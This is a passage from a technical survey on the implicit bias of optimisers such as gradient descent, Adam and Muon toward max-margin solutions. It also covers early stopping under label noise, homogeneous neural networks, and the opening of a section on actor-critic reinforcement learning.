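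Shamir asks how many training examples already have a reasonable margin, instead of how close the worst one is to the maximum. Take gradient flow on the average exponential loss, starting from zero, and suppose the loss has fallen to ε. The vector z = (ln(1/ε)/γ)ū, where ū is the max-margin direction, gives every example a score of at least ln(1/ε), so its loss is no higher than ε. By the weak guarantee described earlier, the weights are at most twice as long as any vector that does at least as well, so

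‖w‖ ≤ 2 ln(1/ε)/γ.

Because the average loss is ε, at most a fraction p of the examples can have a loss of ε/p or more. All the others have scores above ln(p/ε). Dividing by the length of w shows that their distance from the boundary is at least

(γ/2) · ln(p/ε)/ln(1/ε).

The loss at time t is at most 1/(γ²t). With γ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000, it is at most 0.0001, so at least 99% of the training examples are at least γ/4 from the decision boundary. The earlier guarantee of 90% of the maximum margin required more than 10^24 steps for 100 examples and a constant step size.

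A margin bound that allows for a few exceptions then gives the error on new data. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, the error after T steps is at most

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks until T is about n, and from then on the second dominates, however long training continues. No learning algorithm can do much better than 1/(γ²n) in this setting. Shamir proved a similar bound for stochastic gradient descent.

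The first term is also close to the best possible. Shamir constructed a dataset with most of its examples at (1, 0) and a few at (−½, 3γ). After T steps of size at most 1, with γ²T at least 1, gradient descent still misclassifies a fraction of about 1/(26γ²T) of the examples. The majority dominates the early steps, and its gradient has to shrink before the minority can change the direction of the weights.

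In an experiment on MNIST, a linear classifier did well on new images while its direction was still far from the max-margin one. Shamir took 14,117 images of the digits 4 and 7 and removed the 212 that a linear classifier still got wrong, which made the dataset separable, with a maximum margin of 0.0187. Shamir then ran gradient descent on 10,000 of the remaining images and used the rest as a test set. After 100,000 steps, the direction was still 0.56 from the max-margin one, an angle of about 33 degrees. The test error stayed close to the training error throughout and levelled off at a small value. Because the difficult images were removed to make the data separable, as the theorem assumes, the experiment doesn't show what happens with noisy labels.

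### How early the direction turns

When training starts from zero, w is partly aligned with the max-margin direction ū from the first step on. This is because w is a sum of training examples with non-negative coefficients, and each example has length at most 1 and a score of at least γ under ū. The cosine of the angle between w and ū is therefore at least γ.

*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies how quickly the weights align with ū from other starting points. For separable data, the exponential or logistic loss and small steps, Bao proved that the weights first leave any starting direction that points away from ū. The cosine between the weights and ū then increases at least as fast as ln ln t, up to a threshold that depends on the data. Bao also proved a matching lower bound, so the cosine can't increase faster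 than this under the same conditions. The threshold is about γ in general and √γ for the most favorable datasets.

With γ = 0.1, those cosines correspond to angles of 84 and 72 degrees, which is weak alignment. The time bound also omits constants that can be enormous. If the average example has a score of 0.5 under ū, the logarithm of the proof's upper bound on the time to turn from 90 to 84 degrees has more than 900 digits.

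In Bao's simulations, the direction does most of its turning early, while the weights are still growing. Shamir's MNIST run reached a cosine of about 0.84, but the proof's threshold, √γ, is only 0.14 for that run's margin. The proof therefore accounts for only a small part of the early turn. Bao lists raising the threshold as an open problem and notes that a purely geometric argument of this kind can't raise it. The theorem concerns only alignment, so it doesn't establish that stopping early lowers the test error.

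### An explanation that doesn't use the margin reached

In *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, Schliserman and Koren (2022) explained good performance on new data by considering how much the weights would change if one training example were missing, rather than by measuring the trained classifier's margin. If the weights would change very little, the model must do almost as well on an example it hasn't seen as on one it has.

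Run gradient descent twice, once on all the data and once without example i. On a smooth convex loss, a gradient step of moderate size never moves two weight vectors further apart. The runs can therefore separate only through the gradient of example i itself. For the logistic loss, that gradient is no longer than the example's loss, which shrinks as training proceeds. Averaged over i, the distance between the runs after T steps is at most

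(η/n) Σ R(w(t)),

where R is the average training loss and the sum covers all T steps. Since R falls almost as fast as 1/t, the sum grows only like (ln T)²/γ². A low training loss therefore keeps the two runs close together, so fitting the data better doesn't compete with doing well on new data.

With γ again the margin over the whole population, Schliserman and Koren proved that the expected test loss is at most a constant times

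(ln T)²/(γ²T) + (ln T)²/(γ²n).

This bounds the loss itself. Soudry and colleagues had shown that this loss must eventually rise if the classifier makes any mistakes, but on such data it rises slowly. With γ = 0.1 and a million examples, the bound's second term, ignoring the constant, is 0.019 after a million steps and 0.076 after a trillion.

The same method gives a different answer for losses with polynomial tails. For a tail like 1/u, the bound on test error is lowest at T = n, where it is of order n^(−1/3), and rises with further training. The limiting margin for this loss can be so small that the usual margin bound guarantees nothing. Early stopping therefore has the better guarantee, although this comparison is between upper bounds, not measured errors.

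### When the labels are noisy

In high dimensions, a training set can be separable even though no classifier can predict the labels perfectly. If there are at least as many linearly independent features as examples, a linear classifier can fit any labels, including wrong ones. Gradient descent will eventually find a classifier that fits them, but the guarantees of Shamir and of Schliserman and Koren don't apply.

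Wu and colleagues analysed this case in their 2025 work on early stopping. The inputs have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and vary in at least n dimensions. An input x has label +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x·w*)) for some true weight vector w*. For many inputs this probability is well away from 0 and 1, so even w* misclassifies a constant fraction of them.

If training never stops, the predicted probabilities become badly wrong. The weights grow without limit in a fixed direction, so the model's probability tends to 0 or 1 for almost every input. An input whose true probability is 0.7 ends up with a squared error of at least 0.09. Wu and colleagues proved that, for every problem in their setting, the average of these squared errors, called the calibration error, stays above a positive constant, and the expected logistic loss on new data tends to infinity. Soudry and colleagues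 treated the growing validation loss as a side effect of longer weights, but in this setting it reflects a real fault in the model.

Stopping at the right time avoids the problem. One rule in the paper stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of w*. Before that step, w* has a lower training loss than the current weights, so by the retained-distance inequality those weights are no further from w* than the origin is. As n grows, the calibration error of the stopped model tends to zero, and its classification error approaches that of w*. The result shows that a good stopping time exists, but the rule requires knowing w*, so a practitioner would have to look for a stopping time with validation data.

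Long training can also make the classifications less accurate, even though they don't depend on the length of the weights. Wu and colleagues studied problems where only a few directions affect the label but the inputs vary in about n ln n dimensions. They proved that in these problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate at least a constant times 1/√(ln n) above the best possible. Ignoring the constant, reducing this excess to 0.1 would take e^100 examples, or more than 10^43. With early stopping, their bounds imply an excess of at most about n^(−1/4) when w* has finite length, so by a similarly rough estimate, ten thousand examples would be enough.

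The lower bound applies to any classifier that fits the noise, whatever its margin. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the max-margin classifier does even worse, with an excess error that stays above a positive constant.

*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) found the same pattern when the noise comes from wrong labels. The inputs form two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ, and each label is flipped with probability p. Training stops once the weights are four times as long as those of the best classifier, Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs within a cluster. This rule also uses information that a practitioner wouldn't have, since it depends on μ and Σ.

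Buna and colleagues proved that the stopped classifier is minimax optimal among all methods when the data's variance decays quickly from one direction to the next. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to 1/i², the stopped classifier's excess error shrinks like n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples. When the dimension is about n ln n, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/ln n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million divides the first rate by 100 but only halves this lower bound.

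They also ran gradient descent on 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions with 10% of the labels flipped. The excess error on new data fell at first and then rose as the model began to fit the wrong labels. Wu and colleagues saw the same fall and rise with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. In both experiments, a validation set large enough to measure the error accurately would have shown the rise.

### Which data suit the maximum margin

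A classifier can fit wrong training labels and still predict well on new data, which is known as benign overfitting. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) studies two clusters with flipped labels and gives conditions under which the max-margin classifier fits every training label and still approaches the best possible error. The main condition is that the random parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, which requires the inputs to vary by similar amounts in many directions.

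A rough calculation with 1,000 training examples in a million dimensions shows why this helps. Each dimension has a variance of 1, the cluster centres are at distance 10 from the origin, and 10% of the labels are flipped. The max-margin weights are then close to the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and divided by a million. The 900 correctly labelled examples outweigh the 100 mislabelled ones, which moves a new example's score about 0.07 in the right direction. The random parts of the training examples are almost perpendicular to the new input, so together they change the score by only about 0.03. The classifier therefore puts only about 1% of new examples in the wrong cluster, even though it has memorised 100 wrong labels.

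The clusters in this calculation are far apart, so almost all the noise comes from the flipped labels. Wu and colleagues proved their lower bound for problems in which the true signal is too weak for any classifier to be reliable. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the results on benign overfitting to inputs with an appended constant. When labels are noisy, the constant can make the conditions for benign overfitting stricter, though not when the variance is the same in every direction.

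The maximum margin is a good target when a linear classifier can separate the whole population with a margin well above 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. In that case, training can stop far short of the maximum margin with little loss of accuracy on new data. The maximum margin can also work when some labels are wrong, if the classes are far apart and the remaining variation is spread evenly over very many dimensions. It is a poor target when the classes overlap and the dimension is only moderately larger than n.

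Even when overfitting is benign, the model's probabilities are unreliable. With 10% of labels flipped, an ideal model would be about 90% confident in most of its predictions, but long training pushes that confidence towards 100%. Soudry and colleagues advise watching validation error, which is enough for someone who needs only the predicted class. For someone who uses the probabilities, validation loss is also worth watching because it penalises this overconfidence.

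## Do other optimisers and neural networks have the same preference?

Most optimisers analysed so far also maximise a margin on separable data, but not always the Euclidean one. Which margin an optimiser maximises depends on how it measures the length of a step, and sometimes on a tiny constant in its update formula or the number of examples it uses per step. For a large class of neural networks, gradient descent also tends to increase a margin, but it can end at a classifier whose margin is far from the largest possible.

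### Each measure of length has its own margin

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean distance. Steepest descent does the same for any norm, or measure of a vector's length. Under the max norm, a vector's length is its largest entry in absolute value, so a step of length 1 can change every weight by 1. Steepest descent then becomes sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute entries, it becomes coordinate descent, which changes only the weight whose partial derivative is largest in absolute value.

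Each norm also has its own margin, the lowest score divided by the norm of w. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that steepest descent on the exponential loss reaches the maximum margin in its own norm. This holds for any separable dataset, any norm and any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. If only one direction attains that maximum, the direction of the weights converges to it.

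A single positive example at (2, 1) is enough to tell the three methods apart. Its gradient always points along (2, 1), so from zero weights gradient descent moves along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). All three classify the example correctly, and each has the largest margin in its own norm:

| Method | Direction | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | L1 margin |
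|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

They classify some new inputs differently. Only sign descent classifies an input at (−1, 1.5) as positive, and only coordinate descent classifies one at (−1, 3) as negative.

The proof generalises Telgarsky's argument for boosting. As in the Euclidean case, the logarithm of the loss falls by almost the maximum margin for each unit of distance moved, but the margin and the distance are now measured in the chosen norm. Coordinate descent on the exponential loss is AdaBoost in different notation, though AdaBoost's usual steps can be larger than the theorem allows.

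Steepest descent has no such guarantee for least squares. Gunasekar and colleagues used steepest descent in a non-Euclidean norm to fit two equations in three unknowns. The solution depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it was not the shortest in that norm. Early steps remain part of a finite solution, whereas on separable data the weights grow without limit and the early steps become negligible.

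Mirror descent, by contrast, has a simple rule for least squares: it ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, where the version used determines how distance is measured. In the entropy version, each step multiplies a weight by exp(−η times its partial derivative) instead of subtracting from it. For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, starting from (1, 1), this version reaches (½, ¼), while gradient descent reaches (0.6, 0.2). If the weights must also sum to 1 and start out equal, the entropy version reaches the perfect fit with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly. Natural gradient descent follows the same path as mirror descent when its steps are infinitely small, but with larger steps its solution depends on their size.

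AdaGrad's limiting direction can depend on the starting point and step size, even on separable data. This optimiser adapts the step for each weight by dividing the partial derivative by the square root of the sum of its squared values so far. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that with the exponential loss these sums stay bounded, because the gradients shrink so quickly. The divisors therefore settle at values that depend partly on the first few gradients. After that, AdaGrad behaves like gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of each weight, and this rescaling can change the limiting direction.

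### Adam: two theorems with different answers

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient g and squared gradient. At each step it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε),

separately for every weight. The stability constant ε prevents division by zero and is usually 10⁻⁸. When the gradient changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. As long as |g| is far above ε, the step is therefore close to η times the sign of g, as in sign descent.

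The 2017 paper that proved the Euclidean theorem included an experiment in which Adam behaved differently from gradient descent. On a small two-dimensional dataset with one coordinate stretched by a factor of 20, gradient descent approached the Euclidean max-margin direction. Adam also classified every training example correctly, but its direction still differed from the max-margin direction after two million passes through the data.

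Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, explained the difference by setting ε to zero. They proved that Adam then maximises the max-norm margin if it uses the full dataset at every step, β₁ is at most β₂, and the step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. With step sizes proportional to t^(−a), the margin gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−a/2) when a is below ⅔, and as t^(−(1−a)) when a is between ⅔ and 1. These rates are much faster than gradient descent's 1/log t, because dividing by √v compensates for the shrinking gradient, much as normalisation does. At a = 1, the guaranteed rate is only 1/log t.

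*Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) proved that full-batch Adam with a constant step size and a fixed positive ε converges instead to the Euclidean max-margin direction. Once the gradients are far smaller than ε, Adam divides the update for every weight by almost the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent with momentum.

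Wang and colleagues also showed that momentum by itself doesn't change the limiting direction. For almost every dataset and any fixed momentum parameter below 1, gradient descent with momentum stays within a bounded distance of ŵ log t. The loss can rise from one step to the next, so their proof tracks the loss plus a multiple of the squared length of the last step. This sum never rises, like the total energy of a ball rolling with friction.

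Each theorem about Adam is correct under its own assumptions, but in practice it matters which one describes a training run of realistic length. Zhang and colleagues ran Adam for a million steps on 50 random examples in 50 dimensions, once with ε = 0 and once with ε = 10⁻⁸. Both runs approached the maximum max-norm margin rather than the maximum Euclidean margin. They had chosen, from ten datasets, the one on which the two max-margin directions differed most.

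*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* works out how long Adam takes to move from one preference to the other. The example at (2, 1) shows why it takes so long. Suppose the loss is exponential, ε is 10⁻⁸ and the running averages equal their current values. At first both weights grow at nearly the same rate. By the time the gradient has shrunk to about ε, the weights are near (6, 6) and the step sizes add up to about 6. After that, the steps point more and more closely along (2, 1), but they also shrink with the gradient, so the weights grow only logarithmically. For their direction to turn halfway from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the step sizes must add up to about 80 million. With step sizes of 0.001/√(t+1), the weights take about ten million steps to get near (6, 6) and more than 10^21 to turn halfway.

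The paper proves that the same separation holds in general for small ε. If the step size is proportional to t^(−a), with a between ⅓ and 1, Adam's updates start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (ln(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)). The classifier then still has nearly the largest max-norm margin. Reaching a Euclidean margin clearly above that of every max-norm solution takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. If a = 1, the updates start to resemble gradient descent only after a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, and reaching the larger Euclidean margin takes a number exponential in such a power.

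In experiments on eight synthetic datasets, the classifier lagged behind the updates as predicted. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, when the updates differed from scaled gradients by only about 6%, the classifier still had 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin between the max-norm solutions and the optimum. The classifier's late turn can improve or worsen predictions on new data long after the training error has reached zero. The paper therefore suggests a link to grokking, in which performance on new data suddenly improves long after training appears to have finished. Its theorems don't cover constant step sizes or mini-batches.

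So for separable linear problems, the max-norm theorem better describes full-batch Adam with a typical ε and a realistic number of steps. The Euclidean theorem gives a limit that training may never come close to.

### Muon and the spectral margin

Muon, a newer optimiser for training large language models, uses the fact that many of a neural network's weights form matrices. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which G stretches vectors in different perpendicular directions. In its ideal form, Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. This operation, called orthogonalisation, makes the update steepest descent under the spectral norm, which measures a matrix by its largest singular value.

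Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that Muon with exact orthogonalisation maximises the spectral margin on separable data. But exact orthogonalisation is expensive for large matrices, so the software approximates it. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, studied the effect of the approximation. The standard version first divides G by its Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of all its entries, plus a constant ε of 10⁻⁷. It then applies the polynomial

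3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values five times, which brings most of them fairly close to 1. These are Newton–Schulz iterations.

Wu and colleagues proved that Muon converges to the Frobenius max-margin direction, as gradient descent does, if the number of iterations is fixed, ε is fixed and positive, and the step size is constant and small enough. Late in training, G is much smaller than ε, so the singular values that enter the polynomial are tiny and only its linear term matters. Each iteration multiplies them by 3.4445, and five iterations multiply them by about 485, so the update is almost exactly a multiple of G. The differences from gradient descent add up to a finite total over all of training, so the two paths stay a bounded distance apart while the weights grow without limit. With the logistic loss, the result also covers the usual forms of momentum.

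Removing ε doesn't restore the spectral preference. Wu and colleagues use a matrix version of the example above, with the single input diag(2, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice the second, and exact Muon makes them equal. Muon with ε = 0 and five iterations of the standard polynomial makes the first weight about 0.62 times the second, a direction that maximises neither margin. This happens because repeatedly applying the polynomial doesn't bring the singular values to exactly 1.

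A gentler polynomial, 1.5s − 0.5s³, does bring every singular value between 0 and 1 closer to 1 with each iteration. With this polynomial, the exponential loss and a fixed ε, Muon recovers the spectral preference if the number of iterations grows like log t and the step sizes shrink like 1/t. The schedule in the proof reaches 69 iterations by step 1,000,000, compared with the usual five. For the standard polynomial, Wu and colleagues could prove recovery only with a randomly varying ε that depends on the gradient's size, and whether a fixed ε would also work is an open question.

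As with Adam, these theorems describe the end of training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a larger ε made Muon turn towards the Frobenius direction earlier. With ε at 10⁻⁷, the update becomes nearly linear only once the gradient is well below about 10⁻¹⁰, so a real run could finish long before Muon turns.

### Training on a few examples at a time

Practical training computes each gradient from a mini-batch, a small part of the data. With suitable step sizes, using mini-batches doesn't change the limit of plain gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues proved the same for gradient descent with momentum. Mini-batches can change the limit of methods that rescale the gradient, because rescaling each mini-batch gradient before adding them up gives a different result from rescaling their sum.

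In the worst case, such a method never learns to classify the data. Li, Tang and Zou give an example for sign descent in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026). After the change of sign, its two inputs can be taken as (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the direction (1, 1) classifies both correctly. Full-batch sign descent starts in that direction. With one example at a time, the first example moves the weights along (1, −1) and the second along (−1, 1). If the weights start at zero, they always have the form (c, −c), which gives the two examples scores of 1.5c and −1.5c. At least one example is always wrong or undecided, whatever the step sizes and the order of the examples.

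Momentum can repair this by averaging the mini-batch gradients before the method rescales them. Li and colleagues proved that steepest descent with momentum approaches a margin of at least

γ − 2(1 − β₁)m(m² − 1)R,

as long as this number is positive. Here γ is the maximum margin in the chosen norm, m is the number of mini-batches per pass through the data, and R bounds the sum of the absolute entries of any input. The bound is demanding. Since γ can't exceed 2R, ten mini-batches per pass require a β₁ of about 0.999 or more. In an experiment with 200 examples in ten mini-batches, a β₁ of 0.99 was already enough for normalised gradient descent to converge to the Euclidean max-margin direction, while 0.5 helped only partly.

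Another remedy is variance reduction, which corrects each mini-batch gradient using a full gradient computed at the start of the pass. Li and colleagues proved that this restores the full-batch limit for any batch size, with or without momentum, although the guaranteed convergence rate is slower.

Adam has momentum, but its divisor creates a separate problem. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, analysed Adam with one example per step and ε = 0. In that case, v averages the squares of the individual gradients, which is not the same as the square of their average. Over one pass through the data, with β₂ close to 1, each weight changes approximately in proportion to

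(Σ g_i)/√(Σ g_i²),

where g_i is example i's partial derivative for that weight. Full-batch Adam would instead divide Σ g_i by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign.

If Adam trains on one example at a time and all the entries of each input have the same absolute value, the divisor is the same for all the weights, and Adam loses its preference for the max norm. Baek and colleagues proved that in this case, with suitably shrinking steps, Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction if the loss tends to zero. One of their datasets consists of the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). Its Euclidean solution is about (0.40, 0.27, 0.23, 0.10), while every max-norm solution gives the first two weights the same value and the fourth at most an eighth of it. In their experiment, full-batch Adam approached the max-norm margin, and single-example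 Adam approached the Euclidean direction.

On other data, the limit can be the Euclidean solution, the max-norm solution or neither. For β₂ close to 1, Baek and colleagues describe it as the maximum-margin solution in a norm that depends on the data, assuming that the weights and the updates both converge in direction. By contrast, they proved that Signum (sign descent with momentum) keeps its max-norm preference at any batch size if the momentum parameter is close enough to 1.

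With one example per step and no momentum, the number of examples in each class can also affect the direction an optimiser converges to. Li and colleagues studied data in which each class has its own input coordinate and examples within a class differ only in size. On these data, sign descent and normalised gradient descent converge to a direction that depends on how many examples each class has, but not on how large they are. Full-batch gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction, which depends on the examples' sizes but not on their number, because extra copies of an example don't change the margin.

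### Networks whose output scales with their weights

The theory for linear classifiers uses the fact that doubling all the weights doubles every score. Many neural networks have a similar property. A network f(x; θ), where θ is the list of all its weights, is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying θ by any positive c multiplies the output by c^k. Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms or skip connections, with k equal to the number of layers. The margin of a homogeneous network is its lowest score divided by ‖θ‖^k.

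Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved that, when these networks are trained by gradient flow, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases once the loss is low enough for every training example to be correctly classified. They also proved that any direction the weights keep returning to is a KKT point of the margin problem, which is to find the shortest θ that gives every example a score of at least 1.

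The first result has a short proof, which Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, simplified. Let L be the total exponential loss, and assume it is below 1. The smoothed margin is ln(1/L)/‖θ‖^k, and its logarithm is

ln ln(1/L) − k ln‖θ‖.

Under gradient flow, L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so the first term grows at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(L ln(1/L)). The length of θ grows at a rate of at most ‖∇L‖, so the second term grows at a rate of at most k‖∇L‖/‖θ‖. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the dot product of θ with the gradient of a score is k times that score. Every score is at least ln(1/L), and therefore

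‖θ‖‖∇L‖ ≥ θ·(−∇L) ≥ kL ln(1/L).

Rearranging this shows that the first term grows at least as fast as the second, so the smoothed margin cannot fall. The smoothed margin differs from the true margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖^k for n examples, which tends to zero as the weights grow.

Lyu and Li's second result left open whether the weights settle on one direction or keep moving among several. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that, for a broad class of homogeneous networks, the weights settle on one direction under gradient flow, so every prediction and the margin also converge.

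### Why the limit may not have the largest margin

For a linear classifier, the KKT conditions are enough to identify the shortest solution, because the set of weights that give every score at least 1 is convex. For a network, this set is usually not convex, so the KKT conditions guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change within the set reduces the length of the weights to first order. This point could be a minimum or a saddle point.

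The example at (2, 1) can show both outcomes in a network with two ReLU units, one for each input coordinate:

f(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁x₁) + v₂ max(0, u₂x₂).

On positive inputs, with all four weights positive, this network is a linear classifier with weights w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂. For given w₁ and w₂, the squared length of θ is smallest when u_i = v_i, and it then equals 2(w₁ + w₂). Minimising the length of θ therefore minimises w₁ + w₂, so training this network with gradient descent gives the same L1 preference as coordinate descent. The minimum-length solution has w = (½, 0) and a squared length of 1.

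If all four weights start at 1, gradient flow approaches the direction (1, 0), but very slowly. Throughout training w₂ equals √w₁, and at t = 1,000,000 w still points about 20 degrees away from (1, 0). Gunasekar and colleagues found a similar change of preference for a weight matrix W = UUᵀ. Assuming the updates and gradients converge in direction, they proved that gradient descent on U approaches a stationary point of a margin problem. The best solution of that problem minimises the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values.

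The outcome is worse if u₁ starts at −1 and the other weights still start at 1. The first unit then outputs zero for this example, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. Only the second unit learns, and the limiting classifier does not depend on x₁, the larger coordinate. The classifier needs weights with a squared length of 2 to give the example a score of 1, so its margin is half the maximum.

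This limit, where the first unit's weights are zero relative to the second's, is a KKT point but not even a local minimum. Raising u₁ and v₁ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.02 to the squared length and 0.02 to the score. The second unit can then contribute 0.02 less to the score, which reduces the squared length by 0.04, so the total squared length falls from 2 to 1.98. Gradient flow never makes this improvement because the first unit stays switched off. This failure occurs whenever u₁ starts negative and u₂ and v₂ start positive, so it doesn't require a finely tuned start.

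Vardi, Shamir and Srebro showed in 2022 that such failures occur in several kinds of networks, including cases where the limit is not locally optimal. The theorems for homogeneous networks therefore show that training moves towards larger margins, but not that it finds the largest one.

### Other optimisers and less regular networks

Tsilivis and colleagues extended Lyu and Li's results from gradient flow to steepest descent with infinitely small steps, in any norm. Once the loss is below 1, the smoothed margin in that norm never decreases, and any limiting direction is a KKT point of the corresponding margin problem. An earlier version, published in 2025, proved the KKT result only for norms whose square is a smooth function, while the final version also covers sign descent and coordinate descent.

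The split between Adam's two theorems also has a counterpart in homogeneous networks. Wang and colleagues report that earlier work showed that Adam without momentum, but with its stability constant, has the same limiting behavior as gradient descent in these networks, while AdaGrad doesn't. Tsilivis and colleagues argue that sign descent may be a better guide to how Adam behaves in real training runs, where the constant has little effect.

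Many modern networks are not homogeneous, because they have bias terms, skip connections or smoother activation functions. For example, if the two-unit network has an output bias b, doubling all the weights quadruples the output of the units but only doubles b, so the total output does not scale with a single power of the weights. As the weights grow, the term with the higher power can come to dominate, which gives some reason to expect similar behavior late in training. Kunin and colleagues extended the theory in 2023 to networks whose parts scale with different powers, and Cai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to non-homogeneous deep networks.

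Li and colleagues also tested their mini-batch results on a network outside the homogeneous theory. They trained a two-layer network with sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, on 1,000 MNIST images. Batch size, momentum and variance reduction affected its spectral margin in qualitatively the same way as in their linear theory. No theorem in their paper covers this network, so the agreement is only suggestive.

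## How was the argument carried over to reinforcement learning?

Hu and colleagues took the inequality that keeps the distance term and replaced the squared distance between weight vectors with a distance between policies. They proved that a simple reinforcement learning method stays within a fixed distance of the optimal policy that chooses all the best actions with equal probability. Each of those actions therefore stays in use, although the algorithm includes nothing to enforce this. However, the distance is large, and the theorem doesn't identify the final policy.

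### States, actions and rewards

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the learning program, called the agent, is in some state s and chooses one of k actions. The environment then returns a reward and a new state, drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This setup is called a Markov decision process. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of choosing action a in state s.

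A reward that arrives j steps from now is multiplied by β^j, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value V_π(s) is the expected total of these discounted rewards when the agent starts in s and follows π. Q_π(s, a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − β), which is 10 for β = 0.9.

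Suppose there is only one state, with four actions that give rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the discount factor β is 0.9. A policy that chooses all four equally often gets an average reward of 0.625 per step, so its value is 6.25. Its Q-values are 6.625, 6.625, 6.125 and 5.625, because each is the action's reward plus 0.9 × 6.25. Every policy that uses only the first two actions is optimal, with a value of 10, however it divides its choices between them. As with separating lines, infinitely many solutions are equally good under the objective.

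Entropy is one way to distinguish between optimal policies. For action probabilities p, it is −Σ p ln p. This is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and ln 2, about 0.69, for one that picks each of the two best actions half the time. Hu and colleagues show that in any problem with finitely many states, the policy that spreads its probability evenly over all the best actions in every state is optimal. They call it the maximum entropy optimal policy, written π̄ here.

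Hu and colleagues study linear softmax policies. Each state is a list of d features, each action a has a weight vector w_a, and the score of action a in state s is s·w_a. The softmax turns the k scores into action probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to add up to 1, as in the cross-entropy loss. Hu and colleagues chose this form partly so that they could compare their results directly with those of Soudry and colleagues and of Ji and Telgarsky. The optimum is again infinitely far away, because a softmax never gives a poor action a probability of exactly zero, and the policy can approach an optimal one only if the scores grow without limit.

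### Why exploration is hard

A classifier trains on a fixed dataset, but an agent collects its own data by acting. If its policy almost never chooses some action, the agent learns almost nothing about that action and may never discover that it is good. Designers usually prevent this by forcing exploration. An ε-greedy method, for example, picks a random action with small probability ε at every step. Other methods reward the policy for high entropy, or project the weights back into a bounded region whenever they leave it.

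The policy also determines how quickly the agent moves between states. If an agent switches between two rooms with probability p at each step, the influence of the starting room on its likely position is multiplied by 1 − 2p per step. With p = 0.25 this influence halves at every step, but with p = 0.001 it takes about 350 steps to halve. The time until the starting point hardly matters is called the mixing time. Before then, the agent's observations mostly reflect where it began.

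Most earlier analyses assumed a single limit on the mixing time for all policies, or made assumptions about the policies that would arise during training. But if a policy uses the door between the rooms rarely enough, its mixing time exceeds any fixed limit, and a learning method without forced exploration might produce such a policy.

### The algorithm

The method is an actor-critic. The critic estimates the Q-values of the current policy, and the actor uses the estimates to change the policy. The actor's weights start at zero, so the first policy chooses every action with equal probability.

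In round i, the agent follows the policy π_i for N steps, starting from whatever state it reached in the previous round. After each step, the critic applies temporal-difference (TD) learning. In a small problem with a separate estimate for every state and action, the rule is

Q̂(s, a) ← Q̂(s, a) + η(r + βQ̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a)),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the next action. If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the estimate for the next state and action is 6, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and a step size of η = 0.1 raises the estimate to 5.14. The general version makes Q̂ a linear function of the features and adjusts its weights, starting from zero in each round. At the end of the round, the critic averages its weights over the N steps.

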